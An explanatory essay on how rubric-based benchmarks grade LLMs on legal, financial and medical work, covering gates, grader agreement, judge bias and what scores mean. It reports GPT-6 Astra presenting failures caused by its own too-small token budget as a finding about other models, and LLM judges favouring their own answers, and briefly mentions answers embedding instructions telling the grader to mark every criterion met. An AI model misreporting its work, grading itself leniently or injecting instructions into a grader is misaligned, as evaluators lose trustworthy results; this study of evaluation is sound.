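One solution is a gate, a criterion that overrides the sum. In *GAPS*, an answer with any catastrophic error fails the question, no matter how much credit it earns for the rest. Another solution is a pass rule, which requires an answer to meet all the critical criteria, or simply all the criteria. The table applies these rules to the invented wiretapping rubric, treating the advice to delete the video as fatal:

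| Memo | Rubric score | Score with a gate | Meets all critical criteria, no fatal error | Meets every positive criterion, no fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets everything right | 1.00 | 1.00 | Pass | Pass |
| Gets everything right but advises deleting the video | 0.69 | 0 | Fail | Fail |
| Explains the right to record and recommends dismissal | 0.69 | 0.69 | Pass | Fail |
| Gets everything right except the right to record | 0.62 | 0.62 | Fail | Fail |

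The second and third memos have the same rubric score, even though one is thorough but tells the client to destroy evidence, and the other is thin but safe. A lawyer would not treat them as equally good. A gate separates them because points earned on other criteria can't make up for failing it.

Catastrophic errors were common enough in *GAPS* for the gate to matter. The rate was close to zero for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude Opus 4's rose from 3.3% on factual questions to 25% on the hardest type, which had only seven questions. A gate also increases the effect of a grader's mistakes. The *GAPS* questions have a little over two catastrophic-error criteria each. If a grader wrongly reported each of these errors in 5% of safe answers, about 11% of safe answers would fail.

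Gates are only one kind of rule that a sum can't express. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) point out in *ExecRubrics* that some criteria are alternatives, and others matter only in certain circumstances. If a patient is allergic to penicillin, for example, a rubric should reward suggesting a different antibiotic and penalise recommending amoxicillin without a warning. They have an LLM turn the rubric into a short computer program that can include such conditions.

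On two of three benchmarks, the best of these programs picked the preferred answer much more often than an LLM judge using the written rubric (75% against 62%, and 91% against 76%). On the third, HealthBench, it did so 53% of the time against the judge's 52%, where guessing would get 50%. The experiment can't show whether conditions are better than sums, because the programs also replaced the LLM judge. It also didn't test expert weights, because the programs weighted every criterion equally.

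BankerToolBench shows how much the choice of rule affects the picture of a single model. These are the results for GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score | 58% |
| Tasks on which its score passed the 80% threshold | 16% |
| Tasks on which it met every critical criterion | 2% |
| Work that bankers would send without changes | 0% |

The average score is the least alarming result and perhaps the least useful to a bank, but it is much better for comparing models. Average scores ranged from 29% to 58% across the nine models, whereas the share of tasks on which a model met every critical criterion was 2% for GPT-5.4, 1% for seven others and 0% for the remaining one. Almost every answer fails this stricter test, so it can't separate promising models from weak ones.

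The team chose the 80% threshold by comparing scores with the ratings of 21 bankers, who reviewed work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They looked for the threshold that best predicted whether a banker thought the work needed light edits at most. Work that scored at least 80% was 3.35 times as likely to get such a rating as work that scored lower. One banker's rating predicted another's about equally well, with a ratio of 3.68. The threshold would probably do somewhat worse on new ratings, since the team chose it to fit these.

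Scores on APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor that covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, are harder to interpret. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* with 75.5%, but the page doesn't explain how a task is scored. Lau and colleagues report that the investment banking tasks typically have fewer than three criteria, and they don't count APEX-Agents among the benchmarks that give partial credit across many criteria. That would be consistent with requiring an answer to meet every criterion to pass, but it doesn't prove that Mercor does so.

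If the leaderboard gave partial credit with equal weights, Sonnet 5.5's score of 75.5% would mean that it met about three quarters of the criteria. If it instead had to meet every criterion to pass a task, and each task had three independent criteria, it would have to meet about 91% of the criteria to pass 75.5% of the tasks.

An all-criteria rule also becomes much harsher as rubrics get longer. If a model had a 91% chance of meeting each criterion, independent of the others, it would meet all 17 in a PRBench legal rubric of median length about 20% of the time. It would meet all 150 in an average BankerToolBench rubric less than once in a million attempts. Actual pass rates would be higher, because a model that meets one criterion is more likely to meet others in the same case. Still, requiring every criterion makes sense only for short rubrics. For longer ones, it seems better to compare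 models by weighted score and to fail any response that makes one of the few errors experts agree are fatal.

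## How reliably graders apply the criteria

Weights, gates and pass rules all take the grader's verdicts as given, but people and LLM judges both get some of them wrong.

### One grading call

Usually, each call to an LLM judge checks one criterion. For the wiretapping request, the judge would receive a memo and the criterion "States that New Hampshire requires both parties to consent to a recording", and return "met" or "not met". A program repeats this for every criterion.

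ProfBench's prompt for the judge contains little more than the answer, the criterion and an instruction to reply only "Yes" or "No". Wang and colleagues found that the judge did 2.2% worse when it had to reply "True" or "False" instead, and 4.5% worse with 1 or 0. Telling the judge that it was an expert, or giving it detailed instructions on how to analyse the answer, did not improve its performance.

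ProfBench's judge doesn't see the original request, partly because Wang and colleagues thought it might confuse the judge. PRBench follows HealthBench's template, which includes the conversation. The conversation helps a judge work out what a vague criterion refers to, but it may also lead the judge to grade how well the response answers the request overall.

Some designers also ask the judge to explain its verdicts. *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), requires a short reason for each verdict and lets the judge reply that it cannot assess a criterion. Reasons help people check the grading, but they don't necessarily improve it. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), a panel of five LLM judges graded HealthBench answers with the official prompt, which asks for an explanation first, and with a simpler one that asks only for the verdict.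 Macro-F1 against the physicians' verdicts was 0.619 with the official prompt and 0.681 with the simpler one.

A judge doesn't need to know how many points a criterion carries. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), the judges grading HealthBench answers did not see the weights. Hiding the weights keeps a judge from changing a verdict to reach the total it thinks an answer deserves, but it also hides whether the criterion describes a merit or a fault. A memo that meets the criterion "Advises the client to delete the video" has a fault, and a judge that treats "met" as praise will give the opposite verdict.

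Han and Kim found a similar mistake while testing their judges. An answer meets one HealthBench criterion only if it does not ask the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that an answer consisting entirely of such questions failed the criterion, but then returned "true". PRBench avoids this kind of double negative with its rule that criteria should describe things present in an answer.

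An answer can also contain text aimed at the grader, such as an instruction to mark every criterion as met, so a judge has to treat the answer purely as material to grade.

### Agreement with experts

To choose PRBench's judge, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three LLMs grade the answers that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave to 101 tasks. The table shows each LLM's average agreement with the two experts, and the experts' agreement with each other:

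| Grader | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

The team chose o4-mini because it was cheaper than GPT-4.1 and about as good.

It is tempting to treat the experts' 0.589 as a ceiling that no judge could be expected to beat, but the real ceiling is probably higher. When two experts disagree, either of them may have made the mistake. A perfect grader would disagree with an expert only when that expert was wrong. If the experts make mistakes independently and equally often, a perfect grader's kappa with each of them would be roughly the square root of their kappa with each other, which is 0.77. The LLM judges' 0.60 therefore suggests that they are about as accurate as one more expert, with a good deal of room left for improvement. (If the experts share some mistakes,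 the ceiling is lower than 0.77.)

ProfBench's experts agreed far more closely. Wang and colleagues had two more professionals with the same expertise regrade 1,127 answer-criterion pairs, and report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.912. Fleiss' kappa works for any number of graders, whereas Cohen's compares only two. It averages the share of grader pairs who agree on each item, then corrects for chance using all graders' pooled verdicts. If half of all verdicts were "met", a kappa of 0.912 would mean that two graders agreed about 96% of the time, and 0.589 would mean 79%.

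The choice of statistic can't explain much of this gap, because the two versions of kappa give the same number when both graders say "met" equally often. Differences in the criteria are a more likely reason. One ProfBench criterion requires the answer to give the volume of sodium hydroxide as 0.11938 litres, plus or minus 0.001. Chemists will rarely disagree about whether a report contains that number, but whether a legal memo "argues" that the client meant to record an illegal search or only mentions it is something two lawyers could easily see differently. ProfBench's writers also spent much longer on each task, and reviewers sent back many of their criteria. Nobody has had the same experts grade both benchmarks, so it's hard to say how much each difference contributes.

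LLM judges don't share in the improvement. ProfBench reports their agreement with the experts as macro-F1, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.792. When two graders say "met" equally often, the two measures have a simple relationship:

macro-F1 = (1 + kappa) / 2

A macro-F1 of 0.792 therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.58, so the judges do about as well on ProfBench as on PRBench, but the humans do much better on ProfBench. The finding that an LLM judge is as good as a second expert seems to hold for PRBench but not for ProfBench. One possible reason is that ProfBench's judge isn't given the request, which the person who wrote the criteria knew well.

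Judges' scores also vary widely between fields, which the averages don't show. Wang and colleagues chose a version of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as their judge. It had a macro-F1 of 0.895 in physics and 0.689 in chemistry. None of the judges they tested scored above 0.702 in chemistry.

Even so, a judge can get many verdicts wrong and still produce a fairly accurate total, because wrongly passing one criterion may offset wrongly failing another. For the three models whose answers ProfBench's experts had graded, the chosen judge's overall scores differed from the experts' by only 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points. As with changes to the weights, this offsetting is little help to a law firm grading a single memo.

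### What physicians disagreed about

HealthBench has by far the largest published set of expert verdicts on rubric criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, made by 186 physicians. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one of the 34 consensus criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

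The graders said "met" 77% of the time, so two verdicts picked at random from the whole set would differ about 35% of the time. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.37, well below the figure for PRBench's experts.

Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model that divides the variation in physicians' verdicts among its sources. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation, which means few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, since answers meet some criteria far more often than others. The model left the remaining 81.8% unexplained.

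That last number includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers, because the model has no term for the answer. For example, when both physicians pass one answer and both fail another, that variation is left unexplained. Two physicians grading the same case differ about 22% of the time, which amounts to a variance of 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. By this rough calculation, disagreement about the same case accounts for about 60% of the variation, real differences between answers for a little over 20%, and the criteria for the rest.

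Hiring different physicians probably wouldn't reduce disagreement much. Seven physicians had unusual grading patterns, but removing their verdicts lowered the rate by only 0.06 percentage points. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed significantly. Choosing different criteria might not help much either, because the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

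Missing information mattered more. In a separate process, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians can apparently agree on how to grade an answer even when medicine can't settle the question. But their odds of disagreeing more than doubled (odds ratio 2.55) when the user had left out information they needed.

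A task should state the facts that the answer depends on. PRBench does this when it names a state, so that both graders and rubric writers know which law applies. If a benchmark leaves out a fact on purpose to see whether the model asks for it, the criteria need to specify how a good answer handles the gap, such as by asking which state the client lives in.

Borgohain and Mariathas point out that these labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Yet if physicians had disagreed on the third group as rarely as on the other two, the overall rate in this sample would have fallen by nearly a third, from 19% to 13%. The percentage of variation explained is small because each case gives only one crude observation, a dispute or no dispute. Even someone who knew that one case had a 28% chance of a dispute and another a 13% chance would usually fail to predict which of them physicians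 would dispute.

More graders per case would help distinguish grading mistakes from ambiguous criteria. Exactly two physicians gave a verdict in 94.1% of the cases, so nearly every dispute is one against one and could have either cause. With ten physicians, a nine-to-one split would suggest a mistake, and a five-to-five split would suggest that the criterion has two reasonable readings. No physician graded a case twice, so the data also can't show how often physicians would disagree with themselves.

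The finding on missing context is also only a correlation. The comparison did not hold the criteria fixed, and the criteria for a conversation with missing facts may be harder to apply. To test the advice, researchers could add the missing facts to half of these conversations and have physicians grade answers to both versions.

### Lenient judges and unfair judges

A judge can be too generous without affecting a ranking, as long as it is equally generous to every model. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how fairly their judges treated three models. For each model, they subtracted the share of criteria that the human graders marked as met from the share that the LLM judge marked as met. The bias index is the largest of the three differences minus the smallest. The table gives the differences in percentage points, and the cost of grading the public half of ProfBench once:

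| Judge | OpenAI's o3 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 4 | Bias index | Macro-F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 | 0.763 | $11.31 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 | 0.679 | $0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6.5 | −5.2 | −10.2 | 5.0 | 0.752 | $20.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.1 | +2.8 | +2.1 | 1.0 | 0.792 | $41.46 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.787 | $0.70 |

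GPT-4.1 scored every model about 5 points too high, which overstates how good the models are but doesn't change which one ranks best. GPT-4.1-nano would have lowered o3's score by nearly 14 points relative to Grok 4's. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 agree with experts almost equally well, as measured by macro-F1, but Claude's bias index is more than five times as high, so agreement with experts is not enough for choosing a judge.

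Wang and colleagues picked GPT-OSS-120B, which matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on their combined measure (macro-F1 minus the bias index) at less than 2% of the cost. Its result is probably slightly too high, because the team chose its reasoning settings after seeing how each one did on the same data. They had it reason at length about physics, chemistry and style, and only briefly about everything else.

The best-known form of unfairness is self-preference, where a judge favours its own answers. Pombal and colleagues looked for it in 12 judges, starting with tasks where a program can check every criterion, such as "contains no commas". They measured how often each judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. They divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio above 1 indicates self-preference.

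On a test of following instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On a programming test, GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on that test, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so this is a large multiple of a small error rate. GPT-5's own failures could also be harder to spot because it makes subtler mistakes. When Pombal and colleagues compared only answers of similar difficulty, the ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 at every difficulty level for which they had data on GPT-5's own failures.

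On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five other LLMs did, after adjusting for how leniently it graded overall. A gap that size can decide which of two leading models ranks first. However, the panel did not include physicians, so GPT-5 may sometimes have been right about its own answers when the panel was wrong. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did not favour itself, and wrongly passed its own answers less often than those of unrelated models.

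Self-preference was stronger for negative criteria and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals than for checking whether an answer followed instructions. It was much milder when judges used rubrics than when they directly compared two answers, probably because a judge that sees its own answer beside another model's can recognise its own style.

PRBench's grading may have favored OpenAI's models, since OpenAI's o4-mini did the grading and OpenAI's GPT-5 models came first. The agreement test doesn't rule this out, because Akyürek and colleagues pooled the verdicts on GPT-5's and Claude's answers. But the likely bias is too small to explain the GPT-5 models' lead. On ProfBench, o4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting scored o3 3.4 points too high, DeepSeek R1 3.3 and Grok 4 1.7. In one run on PRBench's hardest tasks, GPT-5 led Grok 4 Fast by 8 points in finance and 5 in law.

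### Guessing the verdict from the criterion

A grader is supposed to check the answer against the criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict an LLM judge's verdicts from the text of HealthBench criteria, without seeing the answers. It predicted verdicts on new criteria better than chance, and on some measures scored above 0.8. It also worked on criteria for research reports.

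A judge whose verdicts can be predicted from the criteria alone isn't necessarily flawed. Most memos on the wiretapping case will mention a right to record the police, but few will give the exact citation "655 F.3d 78". Anyone who has noticed that models often miss exact citations can predict many of even a perfect judge's verdicts without reading the memos.

Bagaria and colleagues saw this problem and ran two more tests. In one, another model wrote two answers to the same question, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge gave both expected verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. In the other test, they kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The judge changed its verdict 16.8% of the time for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

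These results are very poor, but the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. A 7-billion-parameter model also wrote the paired answers and the reversed criteria. The team checked its work, but some pairs may still not have been true opposites. Bagaria and colleagues argue that model capacity is not the problem, but that is hard to establish from a single small judge. Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that capacity matters a lot. When they had three models grade chatbot answers, Gemini 3 Flash had an average kappa of 0.679 with the reference labels, and the small Llama 3.1 8B had about zero.

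The study is good evidence against using very small judges, and the reversal test is worth copying. Anyone running a benchmark could write one memo that meets a criterion and one that doesn't, then check whether the judge can tell them apart.

### Clearer wording and the wrong consensus

If several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. It seems natural to find the disputed criteria and rewrite them until the judges agree, which requires no experts at all. Han and Kim tested this with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google:

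1. A language model splits the rubric into separate clauses.
2. All five judges grade a sample of answers on every clause.
3. The language model rewrites the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, using the judges' reasons and, where possible, examples of clear passes and failures.
4. The judges grade new answers with the edited rubric.

As a control, the same editor rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

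As intended, the procedure increased the judges' agreement with one another on a set of news summaries that experts had rated from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that also works for ratings) rose from 0.577 to 0.646, compared with 0.572 in the control. But the judges' ratings did not move closer to the experts'. The rank correlation between the two was 0.501 with the original rubric and 0.494 with the edited one. It was highest, at 0.516, when the editor had rewritten the other clauses, though that difference could be chance.

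Rewording a criterion can make judges agree on a reading its writer did not intend. Suppose a criterion reads "Explains the consent rule". Some judges pass any memo that states the rule, and others pass only memos that apply it to the client's recording. An editor changes the criterion to "States that New Hampshire requires both parties to consent", and now all the judges agree. If the lawyer who wrote the criterion wanted the rule applied to the facts, the judges have agreed on the wrong reading. The editor could not have learned from their earlier disagreement which reading the lawyer intended.

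On HealthBench, the edits did not significantly change either kind of agreement. This was a weak test, because the editor rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the graded cases. The edits also had no clear effect on a third dataset, which contained chatbot conversations.

Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean. Deciding this should take little effort for a benchmark like PRBench, because the organisers can ask the expert who wrote the criterion.

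### Four ways to improve the verdicts

A common recommendation is to grade each criterion in a separate call. Rao and Callison-Burch do this in Autorubric so that a strong impression on one criterion doesn't affect the verdict on the next. Han and Kim cite a 2026 study by Huynh and colleagues in which separate calls tended to bring LLM graders closer to humans. Pombal and colleagues found that judges favoured their own answers slightly more when they saw one criterion at a time. A larger drawback is the number of calls, since five judges grading an average PRBench rubric this way would need 88 calls for one answer.

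A second remedy is to show the judge some answers that people have already graded. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this on students' answers to college chemistry exams. Five examples raised the judge's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% on 819 verdicts. The examples corrected 54 wrong verdicts and made 32 right ones wrong. A much older and smaller model that other researchers had trained on this kind of grading reached 86.8%. Exams suit this method because hundreds of students answer the same question. In PRBench each task has its own criteria, so an expert would first have to grade several answers to every task.

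The most popular remedy is to take a majority vote among several judges, but this can't correct an error that most of them share. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. LLM judges often make the same mistakes, so voting improves their accuracy by less than that.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested panels on 80 chatbot answers, each with six criteria. (Most of these criteria had more than two levels, which makes exact agreement harder, and a language model wrote the reference labels.) Asking Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly and taking a vote raised its accuracy by 1.1 percentage points at best. The same method made a small GPT model worse. A panel of three different models did worse than its best member:

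| Remedy | What the test measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five graded examples | Accuracy on chemistry exams | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Repeated votes by Gemini 3 Flash | Accuracy on chatbot answers | 60.4% | 61.5% |
| Panel of three different models | Accuracy on chatbot answers | 60.4% (best member) | 57.1% |
| Rewriting disputed clauses | Rank correlation with experts on news summaries | 0.501 | 0.494 |

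The other two judges on that panel were only 51.0% and 19.4% accurate, so they often outvoted the best judge. Panels of strong judges do better. When Pombal and colleagues combined the largest judge from each of five model families, the panel was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. Each panel result in the table comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

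A second judge can show how much a score depends on the judge, even if nobody combines the verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports by three AI research agents on 931 criteria. The judges agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53, and ranked the agents in the same order. But OpenAI's agent scored 0.62 with Claude as the judge and 0.77 with Gemini. A rubric score therefore means little unless the judge is named, and scores from different judges should not be ranked together.

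The last remedy is to drop the criteria that judges can't apply consistently. Pombal and colleagues found that removing criteria with low agreement reduced self-preference. Han and Kim report that a method called CalibratedRubric, which filters criteria using only the judges' agreement with one another, brought the remaining verdicts closer to human labels on JudgmentBench. This is consistent with Han and Kim's own result, because deleting a disputed criterion doesn't change the meaning of the others, while rewriting it commits the judges to one reading.

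However, the criteria that judges dispute are often the ones that test judgment. Claude and Gemini disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, about twice the rate for criteria about listing items or going into depth. Removing disputed criteria from a legal rubric might keep the criterion on citing *Glik* but drop the one on whether the memo applies the case correctly to the client's driveway. For professional work, it seems better to keep disputed criteria and have experts grade them.

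## What each kind of score tells a reader about a model

Even if graders applied every criterion correctly, a reader would still have to work out what the score means. Akyürek and colleagues call rubric scores interpretable and arena scores difficult to interpret, but interpreting a score can mean at least three things. A law firm may want to know why a model got its score, to see whether it agrees with the reasons. It may want to know which skills the model has or lacks. Or it may only want to know whether the model's memos are good enough to use. A score can be very helpful for one of these purposes and useless for another.

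### Tracing a score to its reasons

Rubric scores are most useful for showing where a model's work fell short. If a memo scores 0.38, the firm can list the criteria it missed and the faults that lost it points, then check each one against the memo. A partner who thinks that predicting a dismissal shouldn't earn 8 points can delete that criterion and recalculate the score. Readers can't break down an arena rating this way because voters don't give reasons. Style control estimates how much length and formatting affect votes in general, but it doesn't explain why a particular memo lost.

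A list of failed criteria shows what an answer lacked, but not always why. On PRBench's hard tasks, access to web search lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's finance score from 0.27 to 0.21 but raised o3's legal score from 0.35 to 0.40, enough to overtake GPT-5. Each figure comes from a single run. Akyürek and colleagues attribute the declines to models relying too heavily on outside sources instead of giving a cohesive answer. No single criterion covers that, so someone had to look beyond the verdicts to find it.

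### Similar totals, different skills

PRBench sorts its criteria into seven categories for finance and eight for law, so each model gets a score in each category as well as a total. The results date from November 2025, and developers have since replaced the leading models, so the category scores are now more useful as an example of the method than as advice on which model to choose.

In law, GPT-5 beat Grok 4 Fast Reasoning by more than 10% on procedural correctness, which covers matters such as deadlines and local filing rules. Grok led by a large margin on risk and ethical disclosure, which covers warnings and disclaimers. Their totals on the hard legal tasks were only 5 points apart (0.38 and 0.33 in one run). Gemini 2.5 Pro was not among the top four models overall but followed instructions very well in both fields. Based on these results, a litigation firm and a public advice service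 could reasonably choose different models.

The categories overlap, though. In the sample finance rubric, giving the correct order for a bank to draw on its credit lines counts as "practical utility", although a wrong order would be a financial mistake. A model's accuracy score therefore doesn't reflect all of its inaccuracies. Category scores are also min-normalised, so they can't be compared directly with the totals.

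The totals in general indexes also hide differences. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, its Capabilities Index, and warns that a specialised model may score low on it despite being very capable in its own field. Lee splits that number by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

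### How many criteria are behind a 0.16?

Akyürek and colleagues also tried a much finer breakdown, by the capability that each criterion requires. They grouped similar capabilities into clusters, then grouped those clusters into a five-level tree, and looked for clusters where one model did far worse than another. On a legal cluster about corporate and international tax, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16. On a similar cluster in finance, the top score was 0.76 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.34.

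To a tax lawyer, 0.64 against 0.16 is much more informative than any total. But Akyürek and colleagues don't report how many criteria either cluster contains, and the error depends on that number. If each verdict were independent, the standard error of the gap between two models would be:

standard error = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of criteria that the two models meet, and n is the number of criteria in the cluster. The middle column of the table gives the resulting 95% margin for the gap of 0.48.

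| Criteria in the cluster | Margin of error for the 0.48 gap | Largest gap expected by luck among all legal clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.37 | about 0.7 |
| 25 | ±0.24 | about 0.44 |
| 100 | ±0.12 | about 0.19 |

Luck could explain much of the gap, because the researchers were searching for large gaps, and a search through many small clusters will find some by chance. The middle column doesn't account for this search, and there the gap looks real even with 10 criteria. The last column does account for it, and assumes two equally good models that each meet a random half of PRBench's 9,092 legal criteria. With 25 criteria per cluster, there are about 364 clusters, and the largest gap between the two models would typically be about 0.44, nearly as large as the one reported.

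Real verdicts aren't independent. Models tend to meet the same easy criteria, which makes chance gaps between their scores smaller. But a model also tends to meet or miss criteria from the same task together. A cluster of 25 criteria might come from only two or three tasks, and a model that misread one task could fail most of the cluster. Repeating the evaluation three times, as PRBench does for its main results, doesn't help with this because the tasks stay the same.

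The gap is very probably real if the cluster has 100 criteria from many tasks, but it could be largely luck if the cluster has 25 from a few. The finance result suggests that international tax separates models, but the weak model there is a different one, so the result doesn't confirm the finding about Grok-4. A score like 0.16 is a good reason to try a model on the firm's own tax questions before relying on it or ruling it out.

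### What arenas show better

Arena also breaks down its rankings by the field of work a request belongs to, whereas PRBench's categories score different aspects of the same answer. A vote for a legal memo applies to the whole memo, so a reader can't tell from a legal ranking whether a model ranks high because it knows the law or because it explains it well.

A single arena category can have millions of votes, so luck affects its scores far less than it affects scores from a cluster of 25 criteria. Dividing PRBench into smaller groups quickly leaves little data in each. Experts labelled every legal task by topic (12 topics) and by the type of decision involved, such as litigation strategy or compliance (10 types, including "other" and "informational"). Combining the two labels would leave about four tasks for each combination.

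Arena requests also come from people who, at least some of the time, wanted an answer, so they better reflect what people ask. Even PRBench based its initial topics on usage data from an arena, Scale AI's Showdown. Experts then adjusted the topics to balance realism with difficulty, so PRBench's average score does not measure the average quality an ordinary user would get.

Voters can also reward qualities that the rubric doesn't list. Suppose one memo in the wiretapping case warns the client to back up the video before the police seize the phone. If no criterion covers this, the warning earns no points. But a lawyer comparing two memos could prefer the one with the warning, and if a model's memos often included such advice, its rating would rise. Voters can also penalize faults that no criterion describes, such as leaving the main advice until the fourth page. However, the rating would not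 show why voters preferred one model's work.

### A standard that staff have to meet

Neither PRBench's total nor an Arena rating shows whether a model's work is acceptable. Arena's scale has no zero. PRBench's scale has a zero and a maximum, but the maximum describes a perfect answer. The published results include no answers by lawyers or finance professionals, so readers can't see what ordinary competent work would score.

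Epoch AI took a different approach in its Automation Reports, which test whether models can do the group's own work. Its staff graded the output by hand, using the standards they apply to human employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October test. Six models each got 11 tasks in five areas:

- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centers
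- research design

Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model, whereas no score on PRBench has a practical meaning like this. Every task was a failure by this standard, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

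Hand grading also showed Epoch specific mistakes it could act on. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too small a token budget for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. When asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart with too much information, even though it had plenty of examples to follow.

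*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round on November 17. Again, none of six models met the standard for employees, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two models scored about the same on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 earlier that month (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6.2 Astra matched it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*).

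The 17-point difference is good evidence that Fable 5.2 was better at Epoch's work, but weak evidence about how much better, because there were so few tasks. If the gap between the two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the 95% margin of error on 11 tasks (the number in October) would also be about 17 points.

It is even weaker evidence about other people's work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields that include chip design, biology, finance and law, but calls it bad at software engineering. Someone choosing between these two models should look for the test with tasks most like their own.

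A grader can also compare a model's work with a standard without using a rubric. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare a model's work on each freelance project with a paid professional's work on the same project. The score is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Like an arena vote, this method compares whole pieces of work, but its standard is fixed because the model's work is always compared with a professional's.

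### Why 0.65 is not 65% of a professional

A score of 0.65 does not imply that a model does 65% of a lawyer's job or is worth 65% as much as a lawyer.

Some rubric points are much easier to earn than others. Hong and colleagues found that models could propose promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Such a model would earn half the points on a rubric with one item for each, although the second task is harder and probably takes a human researcher much longer.

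The remaining errors also take time to find and fix. Suppose a lawyer needs five hours to write a memo, and a model provides a draft that scores 0.65. The lawyer doesn't know which 35% is missing or wrong, so checking the whole draft takes two hours and repairing it takes two more. The draft has saved one hour, or 20% of the time. If checking and repairing took six hours, using the draft would add an hour.

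An answer can also be more useful than its score suggests. On PRBench's sample finance rubric, an answer that met only the four critically important criteria would score 40/124, or 0.32, but could still be good enough to use. Someone who saw only the totals would prefer an answer that missed those four and met all the others, which would score 0.68.

Comparing a model with a professional also requires a professional's score. PRBench asked its experts to cover every aspect of a perfect response, which a competent lawyer with a deadline may not write. A model that scored 0.65 would be close to the level of such lawyers if they averaged 0.70 on the same tasks, but far below it if they averaged 0.95.

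Even a perfect score would reflect only part of the job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of digital work, including the Remote Labor Index. They expect progress on these benchmarks to track real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not imply that AI could do all of a profession's work. The lawyer in the wiretapping case, for example, had to get the facts from the client and decide what to ask before there was any request to grade.

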